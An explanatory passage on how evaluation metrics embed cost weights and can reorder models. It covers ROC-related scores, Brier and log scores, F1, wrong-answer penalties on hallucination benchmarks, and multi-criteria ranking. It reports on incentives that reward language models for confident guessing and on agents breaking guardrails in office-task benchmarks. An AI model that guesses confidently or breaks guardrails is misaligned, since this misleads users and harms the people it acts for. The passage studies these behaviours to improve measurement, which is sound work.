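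A smaller disagreement concerns prevalence. Flach and colleagues point out that H is closely related to the area under the cost curve, which is a model's average lowest cost when all values of PC(+) are equally likely. H averages over *c* instead of PC(+) and uses a hump-shaped distribution instead of a uniform one, and they find neither choice better justified than the one it replaces. But an evaluator who knows the prevalence and is unsure only about the costs should average over *c*, because averaging over PC(+) treats the prevalence as uncertain too.

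### The Brier score

Many users take the model's probabilities at face value instead of tuning a threshold or picking one at random. The Brier score suits these users better. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that it equals the average cost when every *c* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the user sets the threshold at *c*, and the two error costs add up to 2.

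Changing the assumption can reorder models. In the ten-case example from the previous section, model X has the better AUC (0.667 against 0.646 for model Y), but model Y has the better Brier score (0.240 against 0.244).

An even spread over *c* puts much of the weight on mild cost ratios, with half on ratios between 1/3 and 3 and only 9% on ratios above 10. The thresholds proposed for the drug tamoxifen, from 1.66% to 3%, get 1.3% of the weight, so a model could be the best available for that decision and still have a mediocre Brier score.

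The log score, another popular measure, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Its weights are proportional to 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)], so values of *c* near 0 and 1 count for much more. This reverses the order of M and N again.

| Score | M | N | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.92 | N |
| H with Beta(2, 2) | 0.69 | 0.60 | M |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.10 | M |
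| Log score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.28 | N |

N's lead on the log score is fragile, because a single positive case among those it rated at 0% would make its score infinite.

### Murphy diagrams

The Brier and log scores are both proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Properness is therefore no reason to prefer one over the other. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) explain in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of the same basic costs, one for each value of *c*, and that the scores differ only in the weights.

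The basic cost at *c* comes from a decision in which the user acts if the forecast is above *c*. Acting when the event doesn't happen costs *c*, failing to act when it does happen costs 1 − *c*, and the other two outcomes cost nothing.

A Murphy diagram plots the average of this cost against *c*. If one forecast's curve is never above another's, that forecast is at least as good under every proper score, whatever the weights. With real data, checking a finite number of values of *c* is enough to establish this. If the curves cross, different proper scores can rank the forecasts differently. The curves for M and N cross at 0.25 and 0.75. M has the lower cost between those values, where the cost ratio falls from 3 to 1/3, and N has the lower cost outside them.

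Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that rules out crossings when two forecasters make ideal use of what they know and one knows everything the other does and more. The better-informed forecaster then wins under every proper score. But Ehm and colleagues add that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal. A model with more data but poor calibration may well lose over part of the range.

For yes-or-no events, a Murphy diagram is a Brier curve drawn at half the height. It also ranks models in the same order as a decision curve at each threshold, so a medical team that already has decision curves can use them to see which model is better at each threshold. Ehm and colleagues' diagrams also cover forecasts of quantities, such as wind speed at a power plant. The diagrams include 95% confidence bands for the difference between two forecasts, but these hold for one point at a time and do not by themselves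 show that one forecast is better across the whole range.

### F1 and other scores with shifting weights

Dyrland and colleagues show that a score can rank all models by expected cost only if it is a weighted sum of the outcome shares, or always rises with such a sum, and the weights are the same for every model. Accuracy meets this condition. So do recall (the share of positives caught) and specificity, although each ignores one kind of error. Precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive), F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient do not meet it.

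F1 combines precision and recall. In terms of counts, it is

**F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)**

A little algebra gives the cost ratio behind it. When two models face the same test set, the one with the higher F1 is also the one with the lower expected cost at a ratio of

**(2 − F1) / F1**

and putting either model's F1 into this formula gives the same winner. A miss thus counts as 9 false alarms when F1 is 0.2, as 3 when it is 0.5, and as 1.2 when it is 0.9. As models on a benchmark improve, the implied cost of a miss falls, although the harm it does in the world is the same as before.

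At the factory, with short-lasting components as the positives, F1 is 0.65 for A and 0.72 for B. The implied ratios are about 2.1 and 1.8, far from the 10 that follows from the first prices, so F1 gives the higher score to the classifier that loses money. F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. With long-lasting components as the positives, the scores are 0.59 for A and 0.77 for B, and the implied weights are larger for the cheaper mistake.

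The Matthews coefficient measures the correlation between predicted and true classes, and it too implies different costs for different models. Dyrland and colleagues found that it ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does when the classes are equally common, but not when one class makes up 90% of cases. As they point out, such near-agreement is no use in practice. An evaluator would need to know the costs to rely on it, and could then calculate the expected cost directly.

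### How often the wrong model wins

The simulation by Dyrland and colleagues, described in the first section, estimates how often this leads to wrong rankings. Accuracy misordered 8.7% of a million pairs of confusion matrices, while gains assessed with errors of standard deviation 0.1 misordered 4%. The simulation drew the true gains uniformly from all possible two-class problems, scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. It also drew the share of positives uniformly from 0 to 1. Each model's success rates on the two classes were drawn independently from a distribution between 0.5 and 1 with a median of 0.85.

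Accuracy did best of the standard scores tested, so F1 and the Matthews coefficient both misordered more than 8.7%. The simulation did not include AUC because it requires a whole curve rather than a single confusion matrix.

These percentages look low partly because many of the comparisons were easy. When the two success rates are independent, one model is better on both in half of all pairs, and both accuracy and roughly assessed gains always rank those pairs correctly. All the mistakes come from the other half, where each model is better on one rate. Accuracy misorders about 17% of these harder pairs, and the assessed gains about 8%. Such pairs are probably more common on a real leaderboard, where models often use similar methods and reduce one error by increasing the other.

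The simulated costs were also mild. An even spread over the possible gains implies that neither error is more than three times as costly as the other in 59% of problems, and that one is more than ten times as costly in only 13%. The medical and financial examples earlier had ratios such as 16 and 35. In the extreme case where only misses matter, accuracy would misorder 25% of such pairs if the classes were equally common, and nearly half, about the same as chance, if positives were very rare.

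The assessed gains are also less reliable when costs are lopsided. At a true ratio of 20, the smaller of the two differences in gain is at most 0.05 on the simulation's scale, so errors of 0.1 in the assessed gains could easily turn 20 into 5. A ratio of 5 would still put most of the weight on the more serious mistake, whereas accuracy weights both equally.

Dyrland and colleagues repeated the exercise with true gains clustered around equal costs, and rough assessments again did better than the standard scores. But both versions assume that misses and false alarms are equally likely to be the worse error, so neither represents a field such as cancer screening, where nearly everyone agrees which error is worse. Their main finding, that rough weights are better than none, probably holds there too, although the percentages would differ.

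### The weights behind common scores

In the table, *p* is the prevalence in the test set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold.

| Score | How the user sets the threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | fixed in advance | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | fixed in advance | (1 − *p*)/*p* |
| Recall | fixed in advance | infinite (false alarms are free) |
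| Specificity | fixed in advance | 0 (misses are free) |
| F1 | fixed in advance | (2 − F1)/F1, so it changes with the score |
| Matthews coefficient | fixed in advance | changes with the model |
| Weighted accuracy | fixed in advance | whatever the evaluator chooses |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | best for the implied ratio | (1 − *p*)/*p* |
| AUC, as Hand reads it | best for each cost | an average that differs from model to model |
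| AUC, as Flach and colleagues read it | at a random case's score | an average with all values of PC(+) equally likely |
| Area under the cost curve | best for each cost | an average with all values of PC(+) equally likely |
| H-measure | best for each cost | an average over a chosen distribution; the current default peaks at (1 − *p*)/*p* |
| Brier score | at *c*, taking the probabilities at face value | an average with half its weight between 1/3 and 3 |
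| Log score | at *c*, taking the probabilities at face value | an average with much more weight on extreme ratios |

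## When a model may decline to answer

A language model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or reply "I don't know". Accuracy counts the last two as equally bad, so a model that guesses when unsure tends to outrank a similar model that declines to answer. Scoring the two differently requires another weight, and changing that weight can also reorder models.

### The wrong-answer penalty

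The usual method gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *k* points for a wrong answer. The average score per question is

**score = share correct − *k* × share wrong**

where *k* is the wrong-answer penalty. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average and declining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if *p* is at least

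**confidence threshold = *k* / (*k* + 1)**

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, 80% for 4 and 90% for 9. With no penalty, the score is plain accuracy and any guess is worth making.

Suppose model A gives more correct answers than model B, but also more wrong ones. They tie at

**swap point = (correct_A − correct_B) / (wrong_A − wrong_B)**

Model A ranks first at penalties below the swap point, and model B ranks first above it. If A had more correct answers than B and no more wrong ones, it would rank above B at every penalty.

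The swap point can be very low. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was correct on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was correct on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined most of the rest. The swap point is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini leads if each wrong answer loses even a tenth of the credit a correct one earns.

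A model that never answers scores 0 at every penalty, so it has the same role as the constant answers on a cost curve. GPT-5-mini scores higher than this only when the penalty is below 16.0/20.8, or about 0.77.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty depends on the value of all three outcomes, not just on the harm of a wrong answer:

***k* = (value of declining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a correct answer − value of declining)**

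Suppose a customer-service assistant saves the firm €4 of staff time with each correct answer and costs it €20 in refunds and complaints with each wrong one. When it declines, an employee takes over at no gain or loss. The penalty is 20/4 = 5. If each handover also annoys customers enough to cost the firm €1, a wrong answer is only €19 worse than declining and a correct one is €5 better, so the penalty falls to 19/5 = 3.8. An evaluator who ignores the harm of declining will set the penalty too high wherever people need an answer and have nowhere else to get one.

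The same reasoning applies to a classifier that can refer uncertain cases to a person. Its expected cost has a third term, the share of cases referred times the cost of a referral, C_R. The best rule is to label a case positive if its probability of being positive is at least 1 − C_R/C_FP, label it negative if the probability is at most C_R/C_FN, and refer everything in between. For the ovarian tumours discussed earlier, a miss counted as much as 16 false alarms. If a second opinion cost a fifth as much as a false alarm, the model should call a tumour malignant if the probability of malignancy is at least 80% and benign if it is at most 1.25%. Two such classifiers may differ in misses, false alarms and referrals, so comparing them takes two cost ratios instead of one.

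### Stated confidence targets

Most benchmarks set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, which rewards building models that guess.

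Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams and in research on classifiers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the rule. They suggest instructing the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. They call *t* a confidence target and give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as examples, with penalties printed as 1, 2 and 9. The 2 is a misprint, since 0.75/0.25 = 3. An evaluator who copied it would reward guesses made with 70% confidence while telling models not to make them. The 2026 paper has the correct figure.

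That paper also describes an equivalent rule, which some readers may find easier, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and declining earns *t*. If declining earns 75% credit, a model does better to decline when it is less than 75% sure. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version, so both rules rank models in the same order.

Kalai and colleagues argue that unless the target is stated, only a model that is always correct can be best in general. This holds across all possible models, but on an actual leaderboard one model may well beat the others at every target. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the application and the user. A benchmark for general use can therefore state several arbitrary targets, but a firm with one application should work out its own.

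### AA-Omniscience in November 2025

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software and other fields. The main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Partly correct answers count as 0. The prompt told models to answer only if confident, but did not state the penalty.

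The paper also reports each model's hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not correct. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrong. Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 64%, so its share wrong is 0.64 × 61%, or about 39%. The table uses the same calculation for two other models, but derives the share wrong for Claude 4.1 Opus from its published score of 4.8.

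| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 3 | Better than silence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | −78 | *k* = 1.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 | *k* = 0.8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 | *k* = 1.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | −50 | *k* = 0.7 |

Opus passes Grok 4 at a penalty of about 0.4. This figure is rough because the published percentages are rounded and Grok 4's 3-point lead in correct answers has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The true value is still probably well below 1, so Opus's first place at the benchmark's own penalty does not depend on the exact penalty chosen.

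Haiku, a much smaller model, overtakes Opus when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 2.1 times the credit for a correct one. At that penalty both models score around −31, and a user would do better with no answers at all. Never answering beats Opus once the penalty exceeds 1.15 times the credit. With penalty and credit equal, never answering would have ranked 4th among the 36 models tested. This ranking is useful information, although Jackson and colleagues call it a limitation of the score, because it means that most of these models were worse than nothing on these questions if a wrong answer did as much harm as a correct one did good.

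This result depends on the questions, which the benchmark's makers deliberately chose to be hard. Suppose half of a firm's questions are easy enough that all the models answer them correctly, and the other half are like the benchmark. Opus is then correct on 68% and wrong on about 16%, and Haiku is correct on 58% and wrong on 11%. The swap point is still 2.1, because both differences have halved. But Opus now scores better than never answering up to a penalty of about 4.4, and Haiku up to 5.3. At a penalty of 3, the firm should use Haiku, whereas on the benchmark's questions it should use neither. An evaluator should therefore check whether the models score better than never answering on a realistic mix of questions before dismissing a swap point as irrelevant.

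### The leaders in December 2026

In December 2026, the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of questions, and it would outscore a model that never answers as long as a wrong answer lost less than about 6.6 times what a correct answer earned. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 2025 figures are not directly comparable and the improvement since then is probably larger than it looks.

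Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest, at 8%. A low rate is weak evidence of how much a model knows, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly all the questions it would get wrong, however many there are.

Carbon's place relative to Fable depends on its accuracy. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Since its hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy can be no higher than about 65%. The table shows where Carbon would pass Fable at that accuracy and at two lower ones.

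| Carbon's accuracy | Share wrong | Passes Fable at |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4% | *k* = 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0% | *k* = 2.9 |
| 40% | 2.4% | *k* = 4.1 |

Fable and Carbon therefore swap ranks at a penalty somewhere above about 1.3. Fable is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the credit for a correct one. At a penalty of 9, Fable scores below zero, and Carbon would score well above zero at any of these accuracies. Unless Carbon's accuracy is below about 20%, both models are worth using at the swap point, which was not true of Opus and Haiku a year earlier.

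### Three retrieval products

Many firms use language models through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a set of documents and then answers from what it finds. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products in August 2026. Each product received the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 factual questions three times. A panel of three language models from different companies graded the answers without being shown which product gave them.

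| Product | Correct | Declined | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Gemini's product has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's leads at all four penalties. Each product's score falls linearly as the penalty rises, and the last two columns imply that second and third place swap at a penalty of about 5.6. At a penalty of 4, which the study uses for its main results, CustomGPT.ai trails Gemini by 0.026, with a 95% interval from 0.090 behind to 0.037 ahead. The test is too small to determine which of them is second at that penalty. OpenAI's lead over Gemini there also narrowly misses significance after the study's correction for multiple comparisons.

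All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this, have released every answer and grade, and do not rank their product first. Some test conditions also put it at a disadvantage. The prompts for the other two products included an instruction to decline if the documents held no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's platform did not pass this instruction on.

However, the penalty matters less than how the study scores the 18 questions whose answers were not in the documents. The study counts any answer to these questions as wrong, even a factually correct one, because the product must have taken it from the model's general knowledge. Gemini answered these questions 98% of the time, compared with 22% for OpenAI and 17% for CustomGPT.ai.

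This rule marked 33 of Gemini's correct answers wrong, but only 6 from each of the others. If these answers counted as correct, Gemini would lead at penalties up to about 1.8, and CustomGPT.ai would not pass it until about 13. The claim that OpenAI leads at penalties from 1 to 9 and the swap at 5.6 therefore both depend on 18 questions and on how the authors chose to score them.

The rule makes sense for a law firm that needs every answer to come from its own files. According to do Rosario and colleagues, a product that falls back on general knowledge would invent answers about private documents, but they did not test this. A buyer who only wants correct answers to questions about public facts should use the ordinary score.

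### Would the models have answered differently?

Every swap point so far comes from re-scoring answers that models gave without being told the penalty. This assumes that they would have given the same answers if they had known the penalty. A model that declines more often as the stakes rise has different shares of correct and wrong answers at each penalty, just as a classifier has different error rates at each threshold. Re-scoring one set of its answers would make it look worse at high penalties than it is.

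Kalai and colleagues tested this on four models that were among the strongest at the start of 2026. They ran SimpleQA with and without the scoring rule stated in each question.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score at *k* = 1, no rule stated | Score at *k* = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
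| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

All four models scored higher with the rule stated, and the order of the last three reversed. Differences between models have a standard error of at most about 0.02, so the original order of neighbouring models could be due to chance. Grok 4's lead of 0.08 over Opus with the rule stated is too large to be explained that way. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison, since they used default settings and did not adjust for the cost of running each model.

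Even the accuracy ranking can change with the prompt. When the question told the models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%. GPT-5-mini then dominated o4-mini, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

The four larger models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

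Other experiments found that stated penalties hardly changed how often models declined to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, several of them smaller or older, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The share of questions they declined barely moved even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions that most of them nearly always got wrong. The researchers also asked each model for its confidence and calculated the score it would have received if an outside program had blocked every answer below the threshold. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models on the exam. The averages were still negative because the models were badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, reported an average confidence of 91%.

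A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily following the stated penalty, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. One model made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of questions, such as declining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one.

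The wording of the prompt can matter more than the penalty it states. In Moon's tests, two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced average refusal rates of 35% and 10%. A ranking based on stated penalties should be repeated with several wordings, because a model's rank may depend on how it responds to one phrase. The tested models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 3 to 8 billion, so these results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

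Training can make a model adjust to the penalty for wrong answers. In a common training method, the model writes several responses to each question, and their rewards are divided by their standard deviation before being compared. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division usually removes the penalty from the calculation. If half the responses to a question are wrong and half are refusals, the wrong ones get an adjusted reward of −1 and the refusals get +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. This helps explain why an earlier attempt to train one model for many penalties failed.

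He and colleagues left out the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets so that the largest penalties did not dominate training. Their model, with 4 billion parameters, declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Over the same range, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target clearly affected the model's behavior, but 81% is still short of the 90% requested. The shortfall was much larger on obscure facts, where the model knew few of the answers.

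The right test depends on whether the deployed prompt will state a penalty. If it won't, re-scoring recorded answers is appropriate, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. If the prompt will state one, the evaluator needs to run the model separately at each penalty value of interest, using the exact prompt.

If a separate program will decide which answers to show, the evaluator should score the model and the program together. Moon tried this by having each model estimate whether its answer was correct and adjusting the estimates with labelled questions. At a 50% threshold, the program scored higher than the prompt with the "I abstain" line for all 12 models. But when the labelled questions came from a general trivia set and the test questions came from another set that included obscure topics, the program scored lower at a 75% threshold than never answering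 would have. The labelled questions therefore need to be like those the users will ask.

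## Weighing many kinds of harm and many criteria

A single ratio of weights is enough when a model can make only two kinds of error. Most error logs have more than two categories, and many leaderboards add up scores for different things, such as accuracy, efficiency and clarity. With several weights, there is no single break-even point. Multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices between options that differ on several criteria, offers methods for this case.

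### Testing the extreme weightings

Suppose that reviewers sort three models' errors into three grades and find these numbers per 1,000 answers.

| Model | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Z | 60 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose that no model dominates another and that the people who will use the model cannot agree on numerical weights. They agree only that a severe error counts at least as much as a serious one, and a serious error at least as much as a minor one.

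That is more useful than it sounds, because a model's total cost can be rewritten as the sum of three parts:

- the minor weight × all errors
- (the serious weight − the minor weight) × serious and severe errors
- (the severe weight − the serious weight) × severe errors

If people agree on the order, none of the three multipliers can be negative. A model with fewer errors than its rival on all three counts therefore has a lower weighted error total at every weighting they would accept. Each count is also the total under one extreme weighting, so testing those three weightings is enough.

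| Extreme weighting | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only severe errors count | 1 | 2 | 2 | X |
| Severe and serious count equally, minor not at all | 11 | 16 | 6 | Z |
| All errors count equally | 51 | 36 | 66 | Y |

Each model comes first once, so the agreed order of severity does not determine which is best. A model's rank range is the best and worst rank it takes over all plausible weights. X ranges from first to second, because it could fall behind both rivals only if serious errors counted more than severe ones, which the agreed order rules out. Y and Z can each rank anywhere from first to third.

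The next step is to ask for slightly more agreement. If everyone also accepts that a severe error is at least ten times as bad as a serious one, and a serious error at least twice as bad as a minor one, the extreme weightings become 0/0/1, 0/1/10 and 1/2/20 (minor/serious/severe). X costs 1, 20 and 80, Y costs 2, 34 and 88, and Z costs 2, 24 and 108. X is now first at all three and therefore at every weighting in between. Two rough judgements have settled first place, although nobody has named an exact weight. (If the counts came from a single test of 1,000 answers, X's lead on severe errors would rest on one error, which is far too few to rely on.)

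Comparing models at the extreme weightings shows whether one beats another at every allowed weighting, but it can miss a model that comes first only at weights between the extremes. For example, a fourth model, W, with 30 minor, 5 serious and 2 severe errors, comes first at none of the three extremes under the original agreement. Yet at weights of 1, 4 and 4, W has a weighted error total of 58, while X, Y and Z each have 84. Buyers often want an all-round model like this. To check whether any allowed weights put a model first, an evaluator can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method available in most spreadsheets.

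### The smallest change that alters the order

An evaluator who already has a weight profile, meaning a named set of weights that represents one user's priorities, may want to know how wrong those weights could be before the ranking changes. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*, find the smallest change in each weight that makes two options swap places. They treat the weight that needs the smallest relative change as the most critical.

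With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the weighted error totals are 115 for X, 130 for Z and 140 for Y. The table gives the smallest change in each weight that would alter this order, with the other two weights held fixed.

| Weight | To displace X from first place | To swap Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, 1 | fall to 0.25 (−75%) | rise to 1.25 (+25%) |
| Serious, 5 | rise to 7.5 (+50%) | fall to 4 (−20%) |
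| Severe, 25 | fall to 10 (−60%) | no change is enough |

The weight on serious errors is the critical one in both columns, so it deserves the most research. The weight on severe errors cannot affect the order of Y and Z because Y and Z make the same number of them.

The same method works for measured scores. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP* gives an example of choosing a house, in which one house's score on financing would have to rise from 27.9% to 48.3% for that house to swap ranks with another.

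Changing one weight at a time can make a ranking look more stable than it is. Changing any single weight by less than 50% does not displace X. But if the serious weight rises by 20% while the other two fall by 20%, the weights become 0.8, 6 and 20, and X and Z tie at 112. Someone who is unsure of one weight is usually unsure of the others too, so the evaluator should also look for the smallest combined change that displaces X.

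### The share of weightings that favour each model

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis varies all the weights at once. A program draws thousands of sets of weights at random from the permitted range, ranks the models under each set and reports how often each model takes each rank. If all weightings that respect the agreed order of severity are equally likely, the shares for the three models are as follows.

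| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20.6% | 79.4% | 0% |
| Y | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Z | 23.8% | 9.5% | 66.7% |

This is more informative than the rank ranges. Y and Z have the same range, but Z ranks first only under less common weights and is usually last, while X is a safe second choice.

The shares in the first column depend heavily on how the program draws the weights, so they can't be read as the chance that each model is best. Treating all permitted weightings as equally likely gives minor, serious and severe errors average weights in the proportions 1, 2.5 and 5.5, which puts little extra weight on errors that might injure someone. If the program instead draws the ratio of serious to minor between 1 and 10, and the ratio of severe to serious between 1 and 100, with every doubling equally likely, X comes first in about 70% of draws, Y in 22% and Z in 8%.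 Both methods respect everything that people agreed on, but they favour different models.

Acceptability shares are most useful when the weights come from real people. If 200 nurses each give a set of weights, the share whose weights rank model X first describes those nurses' priorities. Without such a survey, the evaluator should report the shares under at least two ways of drawing the weights.

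### When adding a model changes the order of the others

A reversal caused by adding or removing a model is a sign of a defect in the scoring method. Such reversals happen when a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

*Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) describes the best-known example, which Belton and Gear published in 1983. Three options have scores on three equally weighted criteria, and higher scores are better.

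| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| A2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The analytic hierarchy process, a widely used decision method, divides each score by the total of its column, so that every column adds up to 1. A2 then comes first with 0.47, ahead of A1 with 0.45. Adding an exact copy of A2 as a fourth option puts A1 first with 0.37, while A2 and its copy get 0.29 each.

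The copy, like A2, is strong in the first column, so it raises that column's total from 11 to 20 and nearly halves A2's share. It raises the total of the second column, where A1 does well, only from 11 to 12. AI developers often submit several close variants of one model, so a leaderboard scored this way could penalise a model because its variants are also listed.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score in each column instead of the total. Adding a copy of an option never changes the highest score, so A2 stays ahead. Thomas Saaty, who devised the original method, objected that nobody should include identical options. But Triantaphyllou and Mann had shown that non-identical options can cause similar contradictions in both methods.

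For example, if a fourth option with scores of 18, 1 and 1 is added to the original three, the highest score on the first criterion doubles. A2's lead on that criterion then counts for half as much, and A1 overtakes A2. The fourth option finishes third.

Adding a model to a benchmark can change the ranking of the models already in it. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, scored eight language models on whether they switch from reporting expert opinion to stating a view of their own when a prompt asks them to. One component of the score measures how much the content of an answer changes with the wording of the request. Liu and Ren divide this component by its 95th percentile among the models tested, and warn that adding one extreme model would change every model's score. The eight models' values range from 0.158 to 0.210. On the published figures, adding a ninth model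 with a value of about 0.25 could be enough to swap Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3 27B in second and third place. Liu and Ren recommend a fixed ceiling for the next version.

Fixed reference points are the right remedy, but they take some care to apply when a score depends on a model's opponents. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such case. Part of the company's index is an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, and converts it to a score using a fixed range from 500 to 2,500. Adding a new model therefore can't change the older models' scores, although models that joined at different times have faced different opponents. Buyers have the same problem when they score each bid's price relative to the cheapest bid, because each score then depends on the other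 bids.

Error counts per 1,000 answers, multiplied by fixed weights, don't have this problem at all, because one model's cost never depends on another's.

### Veto rules

A weighted sum is the wrong tool when nothing can make up for a failure. An assistant that updates 50 customer records correctly has not made up for emailing the customer list to a stranger.

One alternative is to multiply scores instead of adding them, with each score raised to the power of its weight. A very low score on one criterion then lowers the overall result more, and a zero on any criterion makes it zero. The choice between adding and multiplying can change a ranking. In an example with four criteria from Triantaphyllou and colleagues, adding puts one option first by 22.0 to 21.5, while multiplying with the same weights puts the other first by less than 1%.

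A veto goes further and gives no credit if a particular failure occurs. Artificial Analysis uses several vetoes. In AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks in simulated business software, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any guardrail, meaning a condition that holds at the start and that the model must not break. Otherwise it scores the share of the task's objectives that it completed. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, gives zero to code that fails any "blocking" check. A test of legal work gives zero to a document with a material hallucination, meaning an invented claim that matters to the result.

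Under such rules, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many completed objectives are worth one broken guardrail. But the rules apply only within a task, and the benchmark then averages scores across tasks. Suppose a careful model completes 70% of the objectives in every task and never breaks a guardrail, so it scores 0.70. A reckless model completes 90% but breaks a guardrail in one task out of five, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and ranks higher.

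Under the veto, deleting a client's files scores zero, the same as doing nothing, much as plain accuracy scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". Deducting a further tenth of a task's credit for each violation would be enough to make the two models tie. Averaging over benchmarks weakens the veto again, because AutomationBench-AA counts for 5% of the company's index. A model that broke a guardrail in every task would therefore lose at most 5% of the maximum index score.

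A veto on the whole model is much stricter. With a limit of 1.5 severe errors per 1,000 answers, only X would pass in the earlier example, whatever the weights. As with other hard limits, which models pass can depend on chance, especially when the errors are rare.

ELECTRE, a less abrupt method from the 1960s, compares options in pairs and weighs the evidence for and against the claim that one is at least as good as the other. A large deficit on one criterion can block the claim even if the option is ahead on all the others. Triantaphyllou and colleagues note that the method sometimes fails to identify a single best option. That is inconvenient for a leaderboard, but it may be the accurate result when one model makes a greater number of severe errors and another makes more errors of every other kind.

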